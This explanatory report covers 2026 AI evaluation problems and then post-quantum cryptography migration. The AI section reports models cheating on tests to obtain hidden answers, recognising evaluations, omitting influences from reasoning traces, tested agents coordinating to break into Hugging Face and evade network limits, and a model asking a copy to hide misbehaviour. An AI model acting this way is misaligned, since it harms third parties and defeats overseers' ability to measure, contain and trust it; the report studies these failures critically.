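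The models did worse on the work in the update that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful. That suggests testers can't yet rely on the systems they are testing to design harder tests.

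### Three scores for one model

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was hard to test both because there were too few long tasks and because the model cheated. It exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task didn't allow, in some cases to get hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup.

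METR then had to decide how to score those attempts, and the answer changed the result by a factor of more than 20:

| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | Far beyond the range METR considers reliable |

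Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

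METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. The conclusion may well be right, but the outside evaluator had to rely partly on the developer's own data to reach it.

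### What a horizon leaves out

Critics doubted the measure long before it ran out of tasks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that 50% success is a low bar, that the tasks cover only software, and that the model would have much more room to improve if METR demanded 95%. When asked for a 99% horizon, METR replies that it would need many more tasks and that a few broken ones could distort the result. That is a reasonable concern, but people who depend on software for something important need to know about the rare failures.

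In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argued that the tasks are contrived and that METR drew its human testers from a small, biased sample of its peers. METR concedes much of the first point. Its testers are new to each task, so they probably take longer than someone who knows the project. Most of its tasks also have clear instructions and a result that a program can score.

Companies have begun to publish data from real work, and the time horizons there are far shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for unclear or impossible requests. Estimates derived from METR's chart were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Agents also complete some longer tasks, but less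 reliably. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March.

These figures are good reasons not to equate a 16-hour horizon with 16 hours of a colleague's work, but they are less reassuring about safety. If testers can't predict from a benchmark how well a model will do an ordinary job, they would also struggle to predict how well it would do a dangerous one.

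### Six months of ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, built ARC-AGI-3 to test how efficiently an AI system learns something new. The player enters an unfamiliar puzzle environment without instructions and must work out its rules and goal by trial and error. People can solve all the environments. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

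OpenAI's headline figure for Astra was 99.9%, but the foundation got either 99.9% or 62.7% depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that the lower score came from the foundation's neutral harness, and the higher one from a harness that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the information the model keeps in view. Only the 62.7% is directly comparable with the 0.50% from March.

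Even the lower figure is a large rise in six months, although the foundation doesn't regard the benchmark as proof of general intelligence. Its puzzles are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect, unlike in the real world. For safety testing, the gap between the two harnesses is at least as important as the rise, because the same model gained 37 percentage points on the same day from better software around it. A developer that tests a model with one harness may underestimate what a customer or a thief could do with the same model and a better harness.

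### A biology trial and its timing

Benchmarks at least give results within weeks, but finding out whether a model makes a person more dangerous requires an experiment with people. Hong and colleagues ran one of the most careful so far. From June to August 2025, they gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses, randomly assigning some to use AI models and the rest to use only the internet. They mainly measured how many people in each group completed the core series.

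Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the work, which is four and five people respectively in groups of about 76. The trial found no sign that AI helped novices complete it.

This result counts against the more confident warnings. Models that score well on written biology questions did not make beginners competent in the laboratory, perhaps because much of the skill is manual. A developer who had judged the danger from written tests alone would probably have overestimated it.

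However, a trial in which nine people finished can't rule out a useful amount of help. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though each difference could have been due to chance. The trial also doesn't show how much AI would help a trained person who already has the manual skills and lacks only a piece of advice.

Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after their last experiment. That is quick for a study of this kind, but newer models were already out. If the horizon on software tasks doubles every four months, it nearly triples in six. Nobody knows whether help with laboratory work improves at anything like that rate, and finding out would take another trial, which would also be out of date when it appeared. The null result is good evidence about the models of mid-2025 and a reason for some scepticism about how much today's models help with laboratory work,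 but it can't replace testing them.

### When models recognise a test

A test shows how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves the same way when it is tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and exploit loopholes in the evaluations, and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before deployment.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use. They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from each, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

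Because the researchers asked the models directly, the experiment doesn't show how often a model wonders unprompted whether it is being tested. It also doesn't show that a model would act differently once it had decided it was in a test. Some of the transcripts may have been easy to identify as tests because test questions tend to be artificial, which testers could fix. The models are also now more than a year old. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment without being asked to sort transcripts, and describes the model's awareness of its situation as substantial.

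### When the reasoning is missing

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and testers read these reasoning traces to look for problems. This works only if the trace contains the reasoning that led to the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. In most of these cases, a tester reading the trace would not have learned why the model gave its answer.

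That experiment may make traces look worse than they are, because a model can take a hint without thinking much about it. Long, difficult plans are harder to carry out without writing anything down, so the trace should be more informative where the danger is greater. But this protection weakens as models learn to do more without writing. *Think Fast*, a study using data up to April 2026, forecast that by 2028 models might complete, without written reasoning, tasks that take a person more than 7 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra, released that September, has probably already reached 15 to 40 minutes.

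The estimate is rough, ranging from 8 minutes to an hour. Astra scored near the top of the test, which creates the same difficulty METR had with its longest tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated about 30 minutes, but only for mathematics. Still, even 8 minutes is above the level the forecast had expected by 2028.

Developers can also accidentally make a model's reasoning traces less accurate. If they penalise the model for writing down bad intentions, it may still have them but learn to leave them out. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding this kind of training.

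### Who gets to look

METR could examine GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning only because OpenAI gave it access. Their confidentiality agreement also let OpenAI review the report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. It therefore warns against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

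A later study of Anthropic had a similar weakness. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company examining whether AI was speeding up its research, and that Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence. The company said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors, which may be true, but outsiders have to take the main finding largely on trust. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's, but that access remains at the company's discretion.

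Independent experts gave eight AI companies low grades for their general safety practices in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 AI Safety Index. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or D-minus. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of extremely capable AI. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, and the grades assess policies and disclosures, not product safety. They also predate the incidents of 2026 and the changes companies made afterward.

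### Acting before the evidence is in

The laboratory trial of AI illustrates what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Suppose an official had to decide in early 2025 whether developers should restrict what their models say about virology. Acting then would have meant relying on written tests, which seem to have overstated the danger to novices, and researchers and students might have needlessly lost a useful tool. The trial's results weren't available until February 2026, and by then the official would no longer have needed to decide about the models it tested.

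More research doesn't remove this dilemma as long as models change faster than researchers can finish a study. Officials and developers can, however, choose measures that they can undo. Several companies did this in 2025 with their biological safeguards, which they can loosen if later evidence is reassuring. Officials and developers can also agree in advance how they will respond to particular test results. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated documents with such commitments in 2025, called frontier AI safety frameworks. These commitments are only as reliable as the tests that trigger them, and GPT-5.6 Sol's three scores show how much a result can depend on the scoring rule.

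### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a test itself caused harm. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. OpenAI described the events in a technical report in August, and METR published a short independent investigation on 26 August.

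METR found that about 1,200 agents took part in the evaluation. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Two weeks earlier, METR had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol looked for hidden information about its tests. The agents in July also used unauthorised means to seek a better result, but they worked together and on someone else's computers.

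Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, dealt with an intruder for days before OpenAI realised that the intruder was its own. The damage seems to have been small, considering what several hundred capable hacking agents could do inside a company that much of the AI industry relies on.

The developer failed to keep the agents from reaching each other and the internet, and didn't find out until about a week after the attack. The incident shows that a model can do harm before release, while its developer is still trying to learn what it can do. The agents were in a test, so this isn't an example of a product released too early. It also doesn't show that the agents wanted power or meant to hurt anyone.

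OpenAI paused some training after the incident. It also reports that its researchers' documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, and that this work grew significantly faster after the company responded to the incident.

### Other incidents in 2026

- Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during evaluations that someone had set up wrongly, some of them as early as April. The Anadolu news agency reported that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.
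- On 19 July there was a breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure during a hacking evaluation, according to a company report that dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, drew attention to.
- Over the summer, OpenAI's agents probed US government websites, as the Associated Press reported in September.
- Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters.
- On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a restriction on its internet access during training and put questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the training run.

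Counts of AI incidents were rising well before this. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) gives about 400 recorded incidents in 2019 and over 7,900 in 2024. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the monitor that produced these counts from news reports. More people used AI in 2024 and more journalists wrote about it, so the count would have risen even if each system had been as safe as before. The count also combines incidents of very different severity, from a faulty chatbot to a serious breach.

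### Did testing fail, or did it work?

Some people think the incidents are weaker evidence than they seem. Testers often remove protections that customers would face, to find out the most a model can do. METR, for example, received a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions alongside the final one. In September the UK's AI Security Institute reported on a pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. The model completed a simulated attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers of the released model would face the filters, so these percentages don't measure the risk from a typical conversation.

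That is a fair objection to using such figures to forecast public harm. It is a weaker defence of the break-ins, because a developer who removes a model's protections has more reason to make sure the test environment can contain it. Someone who stole the model's weights could also run it without the company's filters.

The small scale of the harm may mean that the agents were never very dangerous, or only that they happened to pursue a fairly harmless goal. An agent that breaks into a company to find out how a test is scored has shown that it can break in, and the next agent could do so with a more harmful goal, whether its own or one a person gave it. Still, an accident that did little damage doesn't justify assuming the worst. The published accounts support only the narrower conclusion that developers could not reliably contain the systems they were testing.

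A developer that looks hard for faults will find more than one that doesn't, so companies that publish their failures shouldn't be judged more harshly than companies that keep quiet. In June, METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because a company that catches cheating and concealment would probably also catch something worse. Testing does sometimes stop a release, as when safety concerns led OpenAI to abandon its planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra.

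The Hugging Face attack, two weeks after that report, casts some doubt on this view, since the victim announced the break-in before the developer knew it was responsible. METR had also qualified its reassurance, saying it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR of cases in which a model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR says an ordinary test before release can't show whether a model has become safer or only better at hiding misbehaviour, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

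## Will encryption be replaced before quantum computers can break it?

Companies have replaced the most exposed part of the encryption behind most web browsing. They have made much less progress on digital signatures and on equipment that stays in use for decades. Nobody knows how long they have to finish. The best-understood designs for breaking RSA need a quantum computer hundreds of times larger than today's largest, but since 2019 researchers have cut the required size by a factor of more than 20.

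### How a repeating cycle gives away a key

Shor's method factors a number by finding the length of a cycle. For example, to factor 15, we can use the powers of 7. Divided by 15, they leave the remainders 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the cycle length is 4. This means that 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. It also equals (7² − 1)(7² + 1), or 48 × 50. Neither 48 nor 50 is a multiple of 15, so each must share a factor with it. The greatest common divisor of 48 and 15 is 3, and that of 50 and 15 is 5.

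For a real key, the steps are the same:

1. Choose a random number *a* smaller than *N*.
2. Find the cycle length *r*, which is the smallest power for which *a*ʳ leaves remainder 1.
3. If *r* is even, calculate *a*^(*r*/2) − 1 and *a*^(*r*/2) + 1, whose product is a multiple of *N*.
4. Find the greatest common divisor of either number and *N*. This is often one of the two secret primes. If it isn't, or if *r* was odd, start again with another *a*.

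A laptop can do every step except the second. In RSA-2048, a common version of RSA, *N* has 617 digits, and the cycle's length can also have hundreds of digits.

A quantum computer can hold a huge number of exponents in one weighted combination and calculate the remainders for all of them together. It then applies the quantum Fourier transform, which makes the contributions cancel except near values that depend on *r*. Reading the qubits after this step gives a number that often lets an ordinary computer work out *r*. If a run fails, the attacker tries again, as *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) explains.

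The same idea breaks elliptic-curve cryptography. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them. The private key is a number *k*, and the public key is the point *Q* = *kG*, which is *k* copies of a public starting point *G* added together. Shor's method computes combinations of the form *xG* + *yQ*. Because *Q* = *kG*, raising *x* by *k* and lowering *y* by 1 gives the same point. The method finds this repeating shift, which reveals *k*.

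Elliptic-curve keys are almost ten times shorter than RSA keys of similar strength, which is why phones and small devices use them. A team led by Google points out that because the keys are shorter, a smaller quantum computer can break them (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

### Why AES is much less exposed

Once two parties share a secret key, they usually encrypt their messages with AES, a symmetric system in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. AES has no known cycle for Shor's method to find. An attacker could instead use Grover's algorithm, another quantum method, to search the possible keys in roughly the square root of the usual number of tries.

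AES-128 has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so a quantum search would still take about 2⁶⁴ steps, too many to be practical. Each step is a full AES calculation that can't start until the previous one finishes. At one step per microsecond, far faster than current designs would allow, the search would take over 500,000 years. A million machines sharing the work would finish only about a thousand times sooner. According to Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026), in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*, the US standards body NIST still approves AES-128, though several agencies recommend 256-bit keys for long-term secrets.

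The weak point of a web connection is therefore its opening exchange, when the browser and server use public-key cryptography to agree on an AES key. An attacker who breaks that exchange gets the key without attacking AES. In *Prepping for post-quantum*, a tutorial for the internet company Cloudflare, Patton and Schwabe (2025) stress that this exchange is the main part of web encryption that needs replacing.

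### Why the machine has to be so large

Designs for code-breaking quantum computers usually assume that a physical qubit makes an error about once in 1,000 operations. One leading design for breaking RSA-2048 needs about 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, the three-qubit operations that make up most of the computation. Without error correction, the calculation would contain millions of errors, and far fewer would ruin it.

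Error correction spreads the information of one dependable "logical" qubit across many physical ones. The machine repeatedly checks the group for errors without reading the information itself. But every added qubit can also fail, a catch-22 that Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* describes. Adding qubits helps only when the physical error rate is below a certain threshold.

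Several machines have passed that threshold in tests of memory. In October 2026 the company Quantinuum reported that its 98-qubit Helios machine made about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds of checking, compared with 772 for Google's Willow chip. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports that errors fell about twelvefold when the group of physical qubits grew from 7 to 19, and again when it grew from 19 to 37.

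A code-breaking machine needs much larger groups of physical qubits because its errors must be far rarer. It also needs extra qubits to prepare the special states that Toffoli gates use up, and to move information around. For these reasons, the RSA-2048 design needs almost 900,000 physical qubits for its 1,399 logical ones, or about 640 each.

### The shrinking requirement

In 2010, breaking RSA-2048 was estimated to take around a billion physical qubits, according to *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026). *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) lowered the estimate to 20 million, and *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025), by Craig Gidney of Google, lowered it to below one million. The 2019 and 2025 designs assume the same error rate and speed, and both use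 a flat grid of superconducting qubits that connect only to their neighbours.

Some 2026 estimates are even lower, but most of them assume different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) uses error-correcting codes that fit more logical qubits into the same number of physical ones but need connections between distant qubits. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) relies on cat qubits, which very rarely suffer one of the two main kinds of error.

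| Target | Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| RSA-2048 | Gidney, May 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| RSA-2048 | Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month |
| RSA-2048 | *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes |

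The 2019 design needs about 160 million qubit-hours, and the 2025 one needs at most about 150 million. Gidney's later design seems to reduce the total work only slightly, mainly by using a smaller machine for longer. That is still important because engineers struggle to provide enough qubits, and an intelligence service could easily wait a week.

The lowest figures deserve more doubt. Babbush and colleagues object that the Pinnacle design needs each qubit to connect to ten others, that its codes have not been extensively simulated and lack efficient decoders, and that such a device might be harder to build than a larger, simpler one. The cat-qubit total roughly doubles, to about 45,000, if the qubits resist one kind of error for only about an hour. In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, Cain, Xu and King (2026) reduce the requirement to 10,000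 movable atoms, but their analysis is theoretical and they acknowledge that substantial engineering challenges remain.

The elliptic-curve estimate may be more worrying than any of these because it uses the conservative flat grid. Babbush and colleagues have two versions of the attack. One runs up to 90 million Toffoli gates on no more than 1,200 logical qubits, while the other gets by with 70 million gates but may need 1,450 qubits. There is little reason to think the estimates have stopped falling. In November, *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used a search guided by language models to cut the gates needed for RSA-2048 from several billion to under one billion, though this requires more logical qubits.

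Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography because they thought the details could help attackers. Instead, they published a mathematical proof that they have circuits of the stated size. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the circuits. But Żarski and colleagues note that in June other researchers openly published a construction whose main step needs comparable resources. Withholding an idea may give defenders a few more months, but they need years to replace the encryption.

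### What today's machines can do

The largest machines have about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, according to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), an assessment of the threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum. The elliptic-curve design needs roughly 400 times as many, and Gidney's needs roughly 750 times as many. The 10,000-atom design, if it worked, would need less than ten times as many. Disagreements about how close the danger is are therefore often about which design someone could build.

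Quantum computers also fall short in the length of calculation they can sustain, which qubit counts don't measure. In July, IBM (2026) announced a calculation on 70 logical qubits that used 468 "T gates", which are simpler than Toffoli gates. Babbush and colleagues' elliptic-curve circuit with the fewest gates uses up to 70 million Toffoli gates, about 150,000 times as many, and each Toffoli gate usually takes several T gates. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites another 2026 design that is claimed to use about 25 million, which would still be over 50,000 times IBM's count.

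The Helios record measured how well logical qubits hold information, not how well they calculate, so it does not close this gap. The Vanguard USA reports that Helios made about seven errors per 100,000 uses of a simple operation between two logical qubits. At that rate, 70 million operations would contain almost 5,000 errors. Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech, who was not involved, called the result impressive but said it remained to be seen whether errors would stay as low in more complex operations.

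### When experts expect a code-breaking machine

For the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Michele Mosca and Marco Piani asked 26 specialists how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer that can factor RSA-2048 within 24 hours. The average answer was 28% to 49% within 10 years and 51% to 70% within 15. The averages are ranges because respondents chose broad bands of probability, which Mosca and Piani interpreted both pessimistically and optimistically.

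These numbers are less exact than they look. In a review also called *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), security consultant Marin Ivezic points out that the survey's middle band ran from 30% to 70%, so two or three people changing their answers could noticeably move the average. The survey had 26 respondents, down from 37 in 2023, and none was based in China. The optimistic average for the chance of a code-breaking machine within 10 years rose from 34% to 49% in a year, but respondents to the 2019 to 2021 surveys gave even higher odds of one by the mid-2030s.

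The survey also closed before the main estimates of 2026 appeared, and it didn't ask about elliptic-curve cryptography, which will probably be broken first. Its respondents might now give earlier dates. But Mosca runs a post-quantum security company and Ivezic founded a quantum consultancy, so both have a commercial reason to see the threat as urgent, though Ivezic's criticisms of the survey are sound.

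### Harvest now, decrypt later

Harvesting puts confidential data at risk before anyone builds a quantum computer that can break the encryption, because the recorded traffic includes the opening exchange, from which such a computer could later recover the key. In a release quoted by CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. Outsiders can't easily check how much is being collected, because copying traffic off a cable need not leave any trace on the victim's computer.

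Mosca expressed the resulting deadline as an inequality. Let *X* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *Y* the number of years it takes to migrate to new cryptography, and *Z* the number of years until a code-breaking quantum computer exists. If

*X* + *Y* > *Z*

then some data will be exposed.

Suppose an organisation has data that must stay secret for 10 years, and needs 4 years to migrate. If it starts in 2026, it sends its last vulnerable message in 2030, and that message must stay secret until 2040. The organisation is safe only if no quantum computer can break its encryption before then. Mosca and Piani's respondents put the chance of such a machine existing within 15 years, or by about 2040, at 51% to 70%, so on their figures the organisation is more likely than not to migrate too late.

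Migrating faster protects only future messages. If the organisation finished in one year, its deadline would move from 2040 to 2037, but everything an adversary had already recorded would stay vulnerable. Even if a hospital that must protect records for 30 years could migrate overnight, the records it sent in 2026 would be safe only if nobody built a quantum computer that could break their encryption before 2056.

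The inequality, however, leaves out the attacker's limited resources. Modern web connections usually create a new key each time, so an attacker has to break the keys one by one. At 18 minutes a key, a single machine running continuously would recover fewer than 30,000 keys a year, unless its owner found a way to attack many at once. The first owners would presumably target the messages of diplomats and weapons designers rather than old shopping orders. For most people's traffic, *Z* should probably be the date when such machines become cheap and plentiful, which is later than when the first one is built.

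### Why signatures follow a different rule

An attacker can't benefit in the same way from harvesting a signature now and forging it later. When a browser checks a bank's signature in 2026, it verifies who is at the other end at that moment. A machine that can forge the signature in 2040 can't be used to impersonate the bank in 2026. For signatures of this kind, *X* drops out, and migration only has to finish before the machine exists.

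But a late migration would be worse for digital signatures than for encrypted data. An attacker who can forge signatures could issue a malicious software update that devices accept as genuine, or log in as an administrator. Defenders also have to switch off the old signature system after adding a new one, because an attacker can exploit the old system as long as devices still accept it. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that signatures are harder to replace than key exchange because they depend on long-lived keys, certificates and other companies' systems.

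Some devices can't change how they check digital signatures, often because the key they use is built into the hardware. These devices must be retired before a quantum computer can break those signatures. An industrial controller installed in 2027 with a 15-year life would have to stay secure until 2042. The NSA stressed this problem in December 2026, after AI companies reported new findings about cryptography. Its advisory warned that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could mean costly hardware replacement later, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026).

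Purchasing rules can't fix Bitcoin's version of this problem. Anyone who can forge an owner's signature can spend their coins, and no bank can reverse the theft. Babbush and colleagues count over 1.7 million bitcoins in an old format that exposes the owner's public key. Many of the owners have probably died or lost their private keys, so nobody can move those coins to a safer format. Whoever first builds a code-breaking quantum computer could take them, unless the Bitcoin community agrees to destroy or lock them first.

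### The replacements

NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for digital signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use lattice cryptography, and SLH-DSA uses hash functions, which scramble data in a way nobody knows how to reverse.

Patton and Schwabe explain the idea behind ML-KEM with ordinary linear equations. Suppose a public key consists of a grid of numbers *A* and a list *t* = *As*, where the list *s* is secret. Anyone could recover *s* by the elimination method that students learn in school. So the key's owner adds a list of small random errors *e*:

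*t* = *As* + *e*

The calculation keeps only remainders after division by 3,329. The errors are small enough for the owner to remove when decrypting a message, but they make the elimination method fail. Nobody knows an efficient way to find *s* at the sizes in use, on either an ordinary or a quantum computer. Nobody has proved that no such way exists, but the same is true of breaking RSA on ordinary computers.

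The new systems are fast, but they send more data. ML-KEM sends 2,272 bytes to agree on a key, compared with 64 for a modern elliptic-curve system. The difference hardly matters for a laptop, but it can matter for a battery-powered sensor on a slow radio link.

### Deadlines

In a November 2024 draft, NIST proposed to discourage RSA-2048 and other systems of similar strength after 2030. It would forbid all the quantum-vulnerable public-key systems in its standards, including the common elliptic curves, after 2035. The US government had already set 2035 as its target and has since brought the date forward for its most important systems.

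President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), on 22 June 2026. The budget office must issue guidance that requires agencies to adopt post-quantum key exchange by 31 December 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. These dates apply only to "high value assets" and "high impact systems", and national security systems follow separate rules. The order also starts work on a rule that would give government contractors until the end of 2030. It offers help to private operators of power grids and hospitals but sets no date for them. The order's requirements depend on funding from Congress.

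Under the European Union's June 2025 roadmap, member states should begin migrating by the end of 2026, finish high-risk uses by the end of 2030, and migrate as many other systems as feasible by 2035, according to Żarski and colleagues. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to identify by 2028 what they need to replace, complete the most important work by 2031, and finish by 2035. Both timetables are largely recommendations.

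If Mosca and Piani's respondents are right, even an organisation that meets the 2035 dates faces a 28% to 49% risk that a quantum computer will be able to break its old encryption at about the same time or earlier. Meeting the dates for high-risk systems leaves more time, but it doesn't protect long-lived secrets that an adversary records before 2030.

### Adoption so far

Post-quantum key exchange has spread quickly on the web. In early 2025, just over 35% of the human traffic reaching Cloudflare, which handles connections for many websites, used post-quantum encryption. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) announced that the share had passed 50% in October 2025, and Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* cites a Cloudflare figure of 73% for 1 December 2026.

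This happened because a few companies that make browsers, operating systems and other widely used software turned the new method on by default, so most users did not have to do anything. Apple, for example, did so in the 2025 versions of its operating systems. The usual method is a hybrid that combines ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve exchange, so an attacker has to break both.

The 73% covers key exchange but not signatures, and only the part of the route between a person's device and Cloudflare, so it doesn't mean that the migration is three-quarters complete. Cloudflare plans to finish its post-quantum signatures by 2029, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline*. Many factory controllers are too old to run the new cryptography, so their owners may have to put a newer device in front of them.

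Large organisations with many old systems are probably much further behind. The Netherlands has a strong quantum industry, yet its Court of Audit reported in February that 71% of the central-government bodies it surveyed had not begun to prepare, according to IO+'s *Big Tech urges post-quantum cryptography switch amid AI threat* (2026). IO+ credits the article to an AI news editor working under supervision, so the figure needs checking against the audit.

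### Quantum communication and sensing

Some companies sell quantum key distribution as an alternative to post-quantum cryptography. It shares a secret key in a way that reveals eavesdroppers. The main risk is that buyers will trust it too much. The technique doesn't prove who is at the other end of the line, so users still need a key they agreed on beforehand or a quantum-resistant signature. Over long distances, practical networks pass keys through relay stations, and anyone who controls a relay can read the keys.

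According to Żarski and colleagues, several national security agencies therefore consider quantum key distribution suitable only for niche uses and recommend post-quantum cryptography as the main defence. The equipment can also have flaws that the underlying physics doesn't rule out and that are hard to test for.

Quantum sensors raise different worries. A gravity or magnetic sensor that is sensitive enough might locate tunnels or submerged submarines. A country that relies on hidden submarines to deter a nuclear attack could then feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. A missile that used quantum sensors to navigate without satellites would also be harder to jam.

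Researchers seem to have published much less about these dangers than about code-breaking. For RSA, anyone can look up how many qubits an attacker needs and compare that with the machines in use. There is no agreed figure for how good a sensor must be to find a submarine in a noisy ocean, so it is hard to say whether the danger is five years away or fifty. Understanding of the risks may well lag behind the technology, but the evidence is too thin to show it.

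### What the sceptics get right

No one has demonstrated a code-breaking quantum computer, and most of the dramatic progress has been theoretical. The two largest machines that *Quantum Horizon* lists both date from 2023. A sceptic can fairly say that estimates of the qubits needed to break encryption have fallen much faster than the machines have improved, and that the estimates can't keep falling forever, because every calculation needs some minimum number of qubits.

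Developers would answer that they stopped prioritizing qubit counts to focus on reducing errors, and the Helios result supports them. A machine with 1,000 poor qubits is no closer to breaking RSA than one with 100. But better error rates don't show that anyone can manufacture, control and cool hundreds of thousands of qubits at once, and that may take the longest.

The stronger objection to replacing encryption quickly is that the new systems may be insecure too. In 2022, researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a promising post-quantum system. Rainbow, a signature system, was also broken with an ordinary computer. HAWK, a lattice-based signature candidate, had passed two rounds of NIST's evaluation before its designers withdrew it in July 2026 because of a newly published attack. An organisation that had rushed to replace elliptic curves with SIKE alone would have avoided a danger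 that might arrive in the 2030s, but exposed itself to an attack that could be carried out on a laptop.

None of the three was a finished NIST standard, and years of public attack kept NIST from standardising SIKE or Rainbow. Hybrids also remove much of the risk for key exchange, since a flaw in the new half leaves the user no worse off than before. They don't prevent ordinary programming mistakes, which become more likely when thousands of organisations rewrite security software to meet the same deadline.

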